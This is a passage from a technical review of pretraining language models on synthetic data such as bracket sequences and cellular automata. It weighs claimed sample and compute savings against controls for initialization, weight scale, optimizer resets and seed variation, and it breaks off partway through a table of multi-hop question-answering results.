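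The same rule applies to pretraining. If both networks in the running example use 2,000 validation examples, n₀ rises to 12,000 and n₁ to 3,000, so the target ratio drops from 10 to 4. The difference n₀ − n₁ is still 9,000, so the break-even number doesn't change. If only the pretrained network uses the validation examples, n₁ is 3,000 while n₀ stays at 10,000, and the difference falls to 7,000.

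Searching for good pretraining data can take more compute than any other stage. If all steps use the same compute, it takes 30 later tasks, each saving 2,000 steps, to make up for the 60,000 steps of final pretraining in *PRECOCIAL*. The search used up to 60,000 more pretraining steps and 100,000 fine-tuning steps, which raises the number of tasks needed to as many as 110. Programs that the search found for puzzles carried over to text and code, so many tasks might be able to share one search, but each would still have to save a meaningful number of steps.

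### What the designer already knows

Human knowledge of the task is harder to count. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can raise a system's skill on a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, without necessarily making it better at new tasks. He gives the example of a lookup table that answers each new situation with the response stored for the most similar old one. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game while learning almost nothing that applied elsewhere.

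A program that generates pretraining exercises supplies both its author's knowledge and unlimited data. The exercises of Ito and colleagues are the clearest case. A programmer who knew enough to write them could also write a short program that solved all 64 contexts perfectly without any samples. That program would have an infinite total ratio under the formulas, but it would not be evidence about learning. The experiment is informative because the network had to combine the parts itself.

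Chollet distinguishes between situations that are new to the system and situations that are also new to its developers. Standard test sets measure only whether a system can handle the first kind. Ito and colleagues' contexts were new to the network but not to the people who wrote the exercises. Balanced brackets and cellular automata contain much less knowledge of any particular text, so if pretraining on them improved results on web pages, the gain would be harder to explain by the designer's knowledge. That knowledge could still contribute, since researchers chose brackets partly because they resemble the nesting of phrases in sentences, and Lee and colleagues found the best complexity for their automata by comparing results on the target data.

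There is no known way to convert a designer's insight into a number of samples, so the ratios can't include it. Researchers can instead limit its influence by fixing the exercises before they choose the target tasks, or by hiding the target from whoever writes the generator. *PRECOCIAL* did the latter for one puzzle, hiding the Blocksworld data from the language model that wrote the generator, and its networks still solved almost as many problems.

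### Are people sample-efficient?

Machines are often compared unfavorably with people. A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours of practice, while self-driving systems train on vastly more data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to a simple version of this comparison. Its author replies in the discussion that people "are fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run".

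The 30 hours spent learning to drive are n₁, and the comparison is with the n₀ of a machine that started from scratch. Twenty years at 16 waking hours a day is about 117,000 hours. If all of them counted towards driving, it would look like one of the most time-consuming skills anyone learns. If they are divided equally among a thousand skills, each gets 117 hours, and learning to drive takes 147. The choice of a thousand is arbitrary, but some division is clearly right, because people use what they learn in childhood about objects, distances and other people's behaviour in almost everything they do later.

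Evolution adds a further phase of training. Chollet draws on a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space. It isn't obvious how to count the samples behind these assumptions. Billions of lives contributed, but natural selection can pass only a little information into the genes, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. Chollet therefore proposes holding this knowledge constant instead of counting it. A fair test for people and machines would come with a list of the assumptions it relies on, keep them close to the innate human ones, and avoid anything that people learn later, such as language.

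The driving example alone can't show whether people have a better learning algorithm, because a better starting point would also explain the 30 hours. To separate the two, an experiment would have to give a person and a machine the same prior knowledge and practice, and nobody can do that with driving.

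## Which controls show that learned structure caused the gain?

Counting samples fairly measures a gain but doesn't explain it. Pretraining on brackets or cellular automata may teach a network something useful, but it also changes the size of the weights, adds training steps and involves an optimizer reset. Any of these changes alone could help later training. Researchers test such explanations with controls, experiments that keep one part of the procedure and remove another.

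### A baseline that started badly

The most damaging control so far concerns the baseline network. Lee and colleagues reported that pretraining a 400-million-weight model on 164 million tokens of cellular-automaton data improved its perplexity by 8.6% after about 9 billion tokens of web text. Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment with the released code, though they had to guess some details, such as the number and width of the layers, and got a gain of 5.4%.

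Stern and colleagues then changed how the embedding table was initialized. The original code drew its values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and they reduced this to 0.02 to match the weights in the body of the model. This improved the model without pretraining by 9.0%, and pretraining on cellular automata then gave no further gain.

Suppose the original baseline has a perplexity of 100. Pretraining lowers it to 94.6, while smaller embeddings alone lower it to 91.0, without any synthetic data. A plausible reason is that each transformer layer adds its output to the token's embedding, so when the embeddings are very large, the layers have little effect early in training. Pretrained layers may produce larger outputs and so be less affected.

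A third way of setting the starting weights, which scales each layer according to its dimensions, also improved the baseline and narrowed the gap. It wasn't the best of the three for this model, but it was the best at the largest text budget in other experiments with a different transformer design. Since the best scheme can differ between setups, a study has to try several.

Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, which was fair, but they did not tune the scale of the embeddings. Their control for starting weights, which imitated simple statistics of pretrained weights, also did worse than pretraining on cellular automata. But such a control can easily miss a badly scaled embedding table, because their procedure draws a new table after the synthetic phase.

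In their reproduction, Stern and colleagues didn't search again for the best amount of cellular-automaton data after changing the embeddings. In separate experiments with 100 million text tokens or fewer, some gain remained over the best of the three schemes. A poor start explains the gain in the reproduced experiment and is a serious concern for any study that tried only one scheme, but it doesn't explain every gain.

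### The size of the weights

Even when pretraining beats a good baseline, it might help only by giving the weights better sizes. Wu, Li and Liang (2022) tested this in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* with T5-Small, a 60-million-weight transformer. They pretrained it on synthetic tasks, then fine-tuned it directly on six other tasks, including summarising news, answering questions about a passage and translating Java into C#. They scored the results on a scale where random weights were 0% and the standard T5-Small, pretrained for 524,000 steps on web text, was 100%.

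To test the effect of the size of the weights, they computed the mean and standard deviation of each block of weights in the pretrained model, then filled a new block with random numbers from a normal distribution that matched both. A block with the entries −1, 2, 2 and 5, for example, has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. The new block has roughly the same mean and standard deviation but keeps nothing else that the network learned.

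| Starting weights | Average share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 0% |
| Random, with one normalisation value lowered | 21% |
| Random, matched to the statistics of Set pretraining | 39% |
| Pretrained on copying | 46% |
| Pretrained on Set (removing duplicates) | 65% |
| Pretrained on Wikipedia for 10,000 steps | 77% |
| Standard T5-Small | 100% |

Random weights with matched statistics recovered about three fifths of the gain from Set. On a test of turning requests into formal commands, they recovered 97% of the gain from pretraining on copying. A large part of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from better-scaled random weights.

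The second row of the table concerns layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers entering a layer and multiplies them by learned values that normally start at 1. After synthetic pretraining, most of the values in front of the attention layers had fallen below 0.4. When Wu and colleagues instead started these values at 0.2, the summarisation score rose from 18.9 to 28.2, compared with 32.8 with Set pretraining. The change had almost no effect on translating Java. The default starting value seems to have been poor for some of these tasks, and Stern and colleagues found the same problem in a different model four years later.

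Shuffling is a stricter test because it keeps every weight's value and changes only the positions. For example, suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the weights 3, 0 in the first row and 0, 3 in the second, so each output is three times one input. If shuffling moves both 3s into the first row, the first output becomes three times the sum of the inputs and the second is always zero, so swapping the two inputs no longer changes the outputs.

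Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of tiny pretrained transformers and then trained them on recall, arithmetic and sorting. Accuracy on recall and arithmetic fell to the level of networks without pretraining, but part of the gain on sorting remained. When they instead added random noise to the pretrained weights, the gain shrank steadily as the noise grew.

Shinnick and colleagues found that shuffling the pretrained weights removed only part of the gain. They pretrained a four-layer transformer on the stack task, then trained it to follow links. The input lists the connections between ten nodes in random order, and the network must name the node a given number of steps from a starting point. Shuffled weights and random weights with matching statistics both did better than an ordinary random start, but they fell far short of the near-perfect accuracy of the intact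 weights, especially on longer chains.

The answer can differ between parts of one network. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) trained image networks to memorise pictures of random pixels, then moved them to a second memorisation task. The fully connected layers passed on a substantial effect, but rescaling the weights almost eliminated it, so weight size explained nearly all of it. Rescaling weakened the effect of the convolutional layers but did not eliminate it.

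These results are consistent if the size of the weights matters most when the standard initialization is bad for the task, and their arrangement matters most when the task needs a particular operation, such as looking up a value. The shuffling tests cover only the second case. Jiang and colleagues and Shinnick and colleagues ran them on small networks that went straight from one synthetic task to another, so the tests don't establish why a large model's perplexity on web text improves. Testing that would require shuffling the weights just before the long training run on text.

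### Sequences with the order removed

A network might also benefit from a superficial property of the synthetic data, such as how often each token appears. Jiang and colleagues took the most helpful generator for each test task and shuffled the tokens within its sequences. A shuffled bracket sequence contains the same brackets, but a network can't use the earlier ones to predict the next one.

The recall task in the table lists 30 keys, each followed by a value, and then repeats one key. The network has to give the matching value. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

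| Task | No pretraining | Best generator | Same generator, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 11.3 | 98.3 | 10.3 |
| Addition | 59.1 | 87.8 | 52.0 |
| Addition, digits reversed | 76.4 | 91.1 | 65.0 |
| Multiplication | 42.7 | 63.5 | 48.4 |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 98.7 | 69.9 |

The gains disappeared on all five tasks. The result is clear for recall, since each of these averages varied by only about a point between runs, but it is weak for reversed addition, because accuracy without pretraining varied by 23 points between runs, which is more than the gain.

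Shuffling the data leaves almost nothing to learn except token frequencies, so it can't identify which kind of order the network needs. A finer control keeps the input and changes the rule. Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, and the gain disappeared there too.

### Attention that is merely sharper

An attention layer has several heads, and each one assigns a weight to every earlier token. Jiang and colleagues noticed that some heads in the pretrained networks put most of their weight on very few tokens. If this concentration is useful in general, the networks may have learned nothing more specific from the synthetic task.

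They measured it by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a head's attention that goes to token i. With natural logarithms, a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.7, and one that divides it among 20 has an entropy of 3.0. After pretraining on the stack task and then training on recall, five of the network's eight heads had an entropy near 0.8 and the other three were near 3.0.

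The researchers next copied only the three sharpest heads into a new network. This gave as much gain as copying all the attention layers, and sometimes more. Copying the three least sharp heads gave no gain, so sharpness identified the useful heads.

One experiment tested whether sharp attention was enough by training a network from random weights on recall, with a penalty that pushed three of its heads towards an entropy of 0.8. It did much worse than a network with pretrained heads. This supports the view that a head must look at the right tokens, and that sharpness follows from having learned where to look. The result is less decisive than the one from shuffling weights, because forcing a head to concentrate before it has learned where to look may interfere with learning. A gentler or later penalty might have done better.

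### Extra steps and the reset problem

A model pretrained on synthetic data has taken more optimizer steps than the baseline. The control is to train another copy for the same number of extra steps on ordinary text. If that copy improves as much, the synthetic data had no special value.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared a 500-step first phase on crossing brackets with one on text held out from the later training data. They tested models of 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights, each trained on four mixtures of text, and averaged scores over ten benchmarks. Compared with no first phase, the text phase changed the score by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 percentage points at the three sizes. The bracket phase beat the text phase in 10 of the 12 combinations of size and mixture, by about one point on average at each size.

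But the text control is flawed because it went through the same optimizer reset as the brackets. The reset is reasonable when the data change completely, but it discards useful information when text follows text. Stern and colleagues skipped the reset when text followed text because it raised the final loss, and their text control had almost the same loss as the baseline. At their smallest compute budget, with 1% of the compute used for the first phase, the control reached 0.9799 bits per byte, compared with 0.9794 for the baseline.

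The right control depends on the claim. To test whether brackets help more than any other kind of first phase, both phases should go through the same procedure, including the reset. To test whether synthetic tokens help more than text tokens, the text phase should use the procedure that works best for text. Lee and colleagues made the second kind of claim, reporting that 164 million tokens of cellular-automaton data led to 5% lower perplexity than 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text. But their text version went through a reset, which probably handicapped it.

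The reset can't explain all of Yamaguchi and colleagues' result, because brackets also beat a baseline with no first phase and so no reset. That gain was at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations. They used the same starting scheme throughout, so its effect remains untested.

An earlier comparison with text was less favourable to synthetic data. In Wu and colleagues' table, 10,000 steps on Wikipedia closed 77% of the gap, while the same number of steps on Set closed 65%. Text did better even on the two target tasks that involve no natural language, translating code and predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction. Pretraining on Set clearly helped, but in that setting there was no sign that it took less compute than text to produce the same gain.

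### Which layers carry the gain

If the gain comes from learned structure, it should be possible to find where in the network that structure sits. Jiang and colleagues copied only the attention layers or only the MLPs of a pretrained model, gave the rest new random weights, and then trained every weight on the target task. These are the recall accuracies for several first tasks, in per cent, where a network without pretraining scored 11.3:

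| First task | All layers | Attention layers only | MLPs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Copy | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Reverse | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| Union | 9.8 | 11.7 | 8.2 |
| Balanced brackets, four types | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

After pretraining on Set, copying the whole model improves recall only slightly over no pretraining, but copying only the attention layers improves it greatly. The pretrained MLPs apparently contain something that helps with Set but interferes with recall. Testing only the whole model would have wrongly suggested that pretraining on Set teaches almost nothing useful for recall.

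The averages for Set don't show how much individual runs varied. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was 26.6 points for the whole model and 27.1 for attention only, as we would expect if the whole model had succeeded in one run and the attention-only version had failed in one. So attention layers from Set probably make success on recall far more likely, but don't guarantee it.

Balanced brackets are an exception, because the whole model reached 98.3% while neither part alone did better than a network without pretraining. The two kinds of layer must work together on this task, so a failed transfer of one part doesn't prove that the part is useless.

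The evidence conflicts on which layers produce the gain on real text. Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers helped most with pure Java code, but that MLPs helped most with natural language. Transferring only the pretrained MLPs let them match the baseline with 42% of the usual web text, compared with 55% when they transferred all layers. Lee and colleagues instead trained on cellular automata, then reset parts of the model to random weights. Resetting the attention layers did the most harm on both web text and code, and keeping the pretrained MLPs made results worse on web text. The studies used different generators and model designs, so both results may hold for the networks tested, but they don't establish that the gain generally comes from the attention layers.

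Lee and colleagues also looked for a specific mechanism, the induction head. This is an attention head that, when a token appears for the second time, looks back to whatever followed it the first time, which lets the model continue a repeated pattern. Models trained on cellular automata contained 22 times as many heads with this kind of look-back as models with random weights. This is direct evidence of learned structure, but weaker evidence that the structure caused the later gain, because the comparison was with untrained models and language models can also learn induction heads from text.

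### A checklist for claimed gains

The controls above rule out particular explanations, but chance and uneven effort can produce a gain in any of these experiments. A reader should also check the following.

- Look for several complete runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Each seed should cover both the synthetic phase and the main one. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most configurations once and reported the variation between checkpoints of that run, which can't stand in for variation between runs. They repeated one comparison at 3 billion weights with three seeds. When runs either succeed or fail, as with Set and recall, the individual results are more informative than the average.

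- Check that the baseline got as much tuning as the pretrained model, including a choice of starting weights. Shinnick and colleagues favoured the baseline instead, tuning the learning rate and weight decay for it and reusing them after the stack task, so their gains may be too small.

- Ask how many generators and settings the researchers tried. If 20 settings all had no effect and each got one run, the best of them would still beat the average run by about 1.9 standard deviations. Jiang and colleagues searched over sequence lengths and numbers of steps for each generator, using perplexity on validation text that was also their main measure of success. Stern and colleagues tuned on one set of text and reported results on another, which avoids this problem.

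- See whether the winning generator was tested on something that played no part in choosing it. Wu and colleagues tried 18 simple tasks on summarisation alone, picked Set as one of the best, and then tested it on five other target tasks, where it also helped. Their summarisation gain of 13.9 points was far too large to be luck, since scores without pretraining varied by about 0.5 between runs. Even so, a good choice may not carry over to another model. In the experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues at 3 billion weights, Set lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points.

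## Do the gains in language models last as text and compute grow?

In the linear model, a good starting point stops helping once there is enough data, but it could help a language model for longer. Many experiments with pre-pretraining stopped below two billion tokens, while large models now often train on tens of trillions, so it matters in practice whether the benefit lasts.

### Large savings from small differences in loss

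Hu and colleagues' 33% saving came from a model trained on crossing brackets and then on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Lee and colleagues found that 164 million tokens of cellular-automaton data lowered the perplexity of a slightly larger model, with 1.6 billion weights, by 5.7%.

Jiang and colleagues got larger savings from much less synthetic data. The last column of the table divides the target tokens saved by the procedural tokens used.

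| Target data | Tokens the baseline used | Procedural tokens | Target data saved | Saved per procedural token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text | 655 million | 2.1 million | 45% | about 140 |
| Python code | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 33% | about 160 |
| Maths problems | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 14% | about 22 |

The exchange rate of 140 web tokens per procedural token cannot hold as the amount of procedural data grows. At that rate, 21 million procedural tokens would replace 2.9 billion tokens of web text, but the baseline used only 655 million. Jiang and colleagues found that 2 to 4 million procedural tokens were enough for a clear gain and that adding more did not always help. The rate therefore describes a one-time benefit at the start of training. They also report clear gains for models with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, with up to 10.5 billion tokens of target data.

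The loss of language models falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small difference in loss, including one due to chance, appears as a large saving in compute. When Stern and colleagues tripled the compute for an ordinary language model, the loss fell by only 5–6%. At that rate, lowering the loss by 1% takes about a fifth more compute.

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, measured how much chance matters. They pretrained models on four kinds of bracket sequence, nested or crossing, with 64 or 128 types of bracket. The models had between 253 million and 884 million weights and used the tokenizer of either Llama 3 or Gemma 3, both families of open language models. Each model then trained on 655 million tokens of English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch or Finnish. Three random seeds for every combination gave 432 pretrained runs.

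The researchers used Hu and colleagues' measure, the net share of tokens saved in reaching the baseline's final loss. If the pretrained model never reached that loss, they reversed the comparison and recorded a negative saving. The savings ranged from −33% to +32%.

The largest models trained on English with the Gemma tokenizer show how unstable the savings were. These models are also the closest in size to the one-billion-weight model of Hu and colleagues.

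| Brackets | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested, 64 types | +16% | −17% | −22% |
| Nested, 128 types | +18% | −19% | +21% |
| Crossing, 64 types | +17% | −22% | −21% |
| Crossing, 128 types | +16% | −22% | −19% |

All four kinds of bracket helped in run 1, and all four hurt in run 2. The reason is probably that the four pretrained models in a run share one baseline, not that brackets became harmful between runs. An unlucky baseline makes every kind of bracket look good. The flat end of the curve magnifies this effect. Riazhskykh and colleagues describe the loss as stable over the last 3,000 of 10,000 steps, so a tiny gap at the end can register as a saving or a loss of 20% or more.

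The smallest models gave steadier results. With the Llama tokenizer, 15 of the 24 combinations of language and bracket type gained in all three runs, 8 were mixed, and 1 lost in all three. With the Gemma tokenizer, 5 gained, 14 were mixed, and 5 lost. The tokenizer may matter because the brackets are written as numbers and Gemma's tokenizer splits every number into digits, so one bracket can become three tokens. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations. This supports the original finding for small models on English.

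Riazhskykh and colleagues also point out that the 33% saving reported by Hu and colleagues came from a single run. A single run can't establish a saving of that size when identical set-ups with different seeds differ by 40 percentage points. However, Riazhskykh and colleagues undertrained their own models, using fewer than three tokens of text per weight, and did not have the compute to tune the training settings.

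### Up to 7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens

Larger models might not need cheap pretraining, since they can learn more from text alone, and longer training might erase the effect of the starting weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested both possibilities in bracket experiments with three model sizes and four mixtures of text, using 21 billion tokens of text per run. C4 is all web text. Marin is mostly web text with about 7% code and maths, SmolLM3 has 15% code and maths, and OLMo3 adds a large share of academic papers. The table gives the change in the average score on ten benchmarks, in percentage points, compared with models that had no bracket phase.

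| Text mixture | 500 million weights | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| SmolLM3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| OLMo3 | +0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Marin | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Average | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

The gain did not shrink as the models grew from 500 million to 3 billion weights, but it did depend on the text and was unusually weak on OLMo3. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspected that code and maths already teach the nested structure that brackets teach, which would make the brackets redundant. They tested this at 3 billion weights by raising the share of maths in Marin from 1.3% to 17%, and the gain stayed at about 2 points. When they removed the web text and left only code and maths, the gain fell to 0.2 points. This result is harder to interpret, because most of the benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English, which a model trained on code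 and maths would answer badly with or without brackets. The weak result on OLMo3 remains unexplained, since SmolLM3 has almost the same share of web text and gained 1.8 points.

The researchers then trained 3-billion-weight models on up to 100 billion tokens of C4 or Marin, and a 7-billion-weight model on 75.5 billion tokens of Marin. These are the average benchmark scores for the 3-billion-weight models on Marin:

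| Text tokens so far | Without brackets | With brackets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 billion | 56.0 | 57.1 |
| 42 billion | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| 63 billion | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| 84 billion | 62.0 | 63.3 |
| 100 billion | 64.7 | 65.9 |

The model pretrained on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, and the baseline scored 62.0 after 84 billion. From this, Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that bracket pretraining saved at least 21 billion tokens and used about 1% of the compute. The compute estimate is right, since the 500-step bracket phase took 3.5 hours on 16 processors and made up about 1% of the steps in a 100-billion-token run.

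The saving is much less secure. It rests on a lead of 0.3 points, and in a separate experiment, three baselines that differed only in their seed spread over 0.5 points. It also comes from comparing unfinished models. The training schedule keeps the step size high for 90% of the run and cuts it at the end, which is why both scores jump between 84 and 100 billion tokens. Someone who planned to stop at 63 billion tokens would have cut the step size earlier and ended with a better model than either of those compared. On C4 and at 7 billion weights, the pretrained model was never as much as 21 billion tokens ahead at any reported checkpoint.

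The evidence for a gain in the scores themselves is better. The pretrained model was ahead at all 14 checkpoints of the three long comparisons, by an average of 1.0 points on C4, 1.3 on Marin and 0.6 for the 7-billion-weight model. These checkpoints come from only three pairs of runs, so they aren't 14 independent tests. But the gain shows no sign of fading between 21 and 100 billion tokens. At 7 billion weights it was largest at the last checkpoint, reaching 1 point at 75.5 billion tokens. That model had seen only 11 tokens per weight by then, compared with 33 for the 3-billion-weight models, so its smaller average gain may come from its shorter training rather than its size.

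As training goes on, a steady gain in score also becomes equivalent to a larger amount of extra text. The Marin baseline rose by 3.7 points when its text doubled from 21 to 42 billion tokens, but by only 2.3 points when it doubled again. A lead that stays near 1.3 points is therefore equivalent to roughly 25% more text at the start of that range and nearly 50% more at the end.

### When text is scarce

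Most of the world's languages have far less than 21 billion tokens of text. Stern and colleagues studied this case by training a 336-million-weight model on 50 million, 100 million or one billion tokens of web text. The two smaller datasets are comparable in size to the language a person may learn from. In these additive comparisons, the researchers searched for the best amount of synthetic data and the best of three ways to set the starting weights.

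Pretraining on either brackets or cellular automata lowered the loss at 50 million and 100 million tokens, even against the best baseline. At one billion tokens, neither beat the baseline with the best starting weights, though both still beat the baselines initialized in the two other ways. Pretraining therefore provided a useful bias, but ordinary text had replaced it by one billion tokens.

In three of the four small-scale cases, the best synthetic phase used five to ten times as many tokens as the main training run. The best amount of cellular-automaton data was 500 million tokens, whether the text budget was 50 million or 100 million. For brackets, it was 20 million tokens before 50 million of text but one billion before 100 million. Such long synthetic phases are still a sensible use of idle processors when no more text exists, but they are far longer than the one Jiang and colleagues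 used, which added only 0.3% more tokens.

Idle processors can also train on the same text again. Stern and colleagues did this in their compute-matched baseline, which used 100 million tokens of text and 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. In other runs, they used the first 1%, 5% or 10% of that compute to train on synthetic data. This raised the loss on unseen text in every case, and the harm levelled off beyond 5%.

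That comparison somewhat favours repetition. By a rough count of the operations a model of that size needs per token, the baseline made about three passes over its text, few enough that repeated text is still nearly as good as fresh text. The experiments don't cover harder cases for repetition, such as a language with 100 million tokens and enough compute for 30 passes.

### When compute is the limit

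Stern and colleagues also ran compute-matched experiments with plentiful text, at three budgets. Besides brackets and cellular automata, they tried their own generator, which they call declarative-reference data. Each document declares made-up values for made-up names, and the model has to recall a name's value when the name appears again. For example, if a document declares that r stands for Q S T, the model should produce Q S T after the next mention of r.

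These are the losses on unseen web text in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Use of the compute | 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on web text | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| 5% on another web collection first | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |
| 1% on cellular automata first | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| 5% on cellular automata first | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
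| 1% on brackets first | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| 5% on brackets first | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| 5% on declarative-reference data first | 0.9827 | 0.9265 | 0.8758 |

The differences are tiny. Judging by how fast the baseline's loss falls with compute, a model that spent 5% of its compute on synthetic data reached the loss the baseline would have reached with 5–8% less compute. A synthetic phase that taught the model nothing would have been equivalent to having 5% less compute, so the actual phase was no better for loss than wasting that compute, and may have done slight harm. With a 1% share, the difference from the baseline is in several cases close to the variation between runs. A first phase on computer code did no better than the synthetic phases.

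The gap to the baseline did not close as the budget grew. Stern and colleagues fitted a power law to each method's results at three budgets and found that no method improved significantly faster with compute than the baseline. Their largest run trained an 881-million-weight model on about 12 times the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size, and the phase of training on brackets or cellular automata again did not improve the loss.

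Stern and colleagues found a few exceptions on benchmarks. CORE combines 22 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, and BLiMP checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one.

| Setting | Method | Test | Baseline | With first phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million text tokens, repeated | 10% declarative-reference | BLiMP | 0.721 | 0.731 |
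| 50 million text tokens, extra compute | Brackets | CORE | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Plentiful text, 10¹⁸ operations | 5% declarative-reference | CORE | 0.088 | 0.108 |
| Plentiful text, 10¹⁸ operations | 1% code | CORE | 0.088 | 0.104 |
| Plentiful text, 10¹⁸ operations | 1% other web text | CORE | 0.088 | 0.106 |

A 1% share of declarative-reference data also helped a little at this budget, with a CORE score of 0.097. None of these results is strong evidence for synthetic data. A CORE score near zero means the model does little better than guessing, and a baseline with 50 million tokens and different starting weights scored 0.031 without any brackets. At 10¹⁸ operations with plentiful text, the phase on other web text helped as much as the synthetic phases.

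The CORE scores at the three budgets also follow a suspicious pattern. Of the 12 alternatives that Stern and colleagues tried, 11 beat the baseline at the smallest budget, all 12 beat it at the middle one, and all 12 fell below it at the largest. Every kind of first phase, including ordinary text, could help small models and hurt bigger ones. A simpler explanation is that the baseline happened to score a little low at the two smaller budgets and a little high at the largest. The same thing seems to have happened in the bracket experiments of Riazhskykh and colleagues.

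### How far the studies really conflict

Differences in the baselines explain much of the disagreement about loss. The choice of units can't explain it, because the 5.7% perplexity gain of Lee and colleagues is about 0.02 bits per byte. That is dozens of times the usual variation between runs in Stern and colleagues' experiments, so they would have easily seen a gain that large. At one billion tokens of text, Stern and colleagues got gains only with starting weights like those of the earlier studies, so the earlier gains were probably real improvements over baselines with poor starting weights.

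This explanation is less certain for Jiang and colleagues' result, because Stern and colleagues did not test the list operations, such as Set and Sort, behind the 45% saving. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that pretraining on Set badly lowered benchmark scores at 3 billion weights. But they trained on about a billion tokens of it, 500 times as many as Jiang and colleagues needed, and Set had helped most when a model learned it only moderately well. A small amount of Set may therefore help while too much hurts. Nobody has tested the small amount on a large model with carefully chosen starting weights.

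The harder conflict is between the benchmark gains of Yamaguchi and colleagues and the null results of Stern and colleagues. Yamaguchi and colleagues added their bracket phase on top of the full text budget, but the extra compute is too small to explain most of the gains. At 21 billion tokens, the phase added 5%, and the Marin baseline's learning curve suggests that 5% more text would have raised its score by about 0.3 points. The actual gain was 1.1 points. At 100 billion tokens, the phase added 1%, which would have raised the score by a few hundredths of a point, and the gain was 1.2 points. A compute-matched experiment would therefore have shown nearly the same result.

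Chance is also a poor explanation, at least for one setting. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the comparison on Marin at 3 billion weights with three seeds and got gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The other 11 combinations of size and text had one run each, so any single figure could be off by a good deal, but chance would not give nearly all of them the same sign.

A more promising explanation is that the studies measured different things. Yamaguchi and colleagues judged their models on benchmarks and did not claim any improvement in the loss on unseen text. Benchmark scores can rise while the average loss barely changes if a model gets better at something that few words depend on. Yamaguchi and colleagues think that brackets teach a model to find an earlier item in a passage. If this skill made one token in a hundred easier to predict by 0.3 bits, the average loss would fall by 0.003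 bits per token, or about 0.0007 bits per byte, which is no bigger than the usual variation between runs. But a test such as LAMBADA, where the model has to supply a final word that can be predicted only from the whole passage, scores only such words. LAMBADA was among the tests that improved most.

The loss results of Stern and colleagues are compatible with a gain of that kind. Their benchmark results challenge it more directly, because CORE includes six of the ten benchmarks that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, including LAMBADA. At 50 billion tokens, the baseline scored 0.263 on CORE, the model with cellular automata 0.264 and the model with brackets 0.262. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of about 0.009, the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 0.007. A gain of 1.3 points would be about 0.013 on this scale, or somewhat more after CORE's correction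 for guessing. The experiment makes a gain of that size unlikely but can't exclude it.

The training recipes also differed. Stern and colleagues used Muon, a newer optimizer, for most of the weights, with an initialization and settings that they or others had tuned for that design. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a variant of Adam, with one initialization and one set of settings for all models up to 3 billion weights. The bracket phase may provide a benefit that a better recipe would provide without it, as apparently happened for loss in the cellular-automaton experiment. If so, the benchmark gain would shrink against a stronger baseline, however many tokens the model trained on.

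The amount of text alone doesn't explain why some studies found gains and others didn't. Yamaguchi and colleagues found gains at 33 tokens per weight, while Stern and colleagues found none in compute-matched runs at about five. The studies also used different recipes and measures of success, so they can't show whether longer training alone would remove the benefit.

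## Does the bias help on new kinds of task?

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that practice with brackets improved a model's answers to questions in English, so something in that practice must carry over to a very different task. How far such skills carry over depends on what is new about the target task. Ito and colleagues' 64 contexts were new combinations of rules that the network had already practised. A harder test keeps one operation, such as looking something up, and changes everything else. A target that uses another kind of data, such as molecules, is harder still when it has no known operation in common with the practice task.

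### Following a chain of facts

Answering "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" takes two steps. The reader must first learn from a passage about the film that Steven Spielberg directed it, then find his birthplace in a passage about him. "Which came out first, *Jaws* or *Alien*?" also requires two facts, but the reader can look them up in either order.

Shinnick and colleagues tested whether the stack task prepares a model for such questions. They trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on it, using about 1% as many tokens as the web text that followed, and then fine-tuned them on one of three question collections. They scored answers by F1, which measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one, here on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages for the smaller model:

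| Questions | Web text only | Stack task first | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 38.10 | 41.99 | 3.9 |
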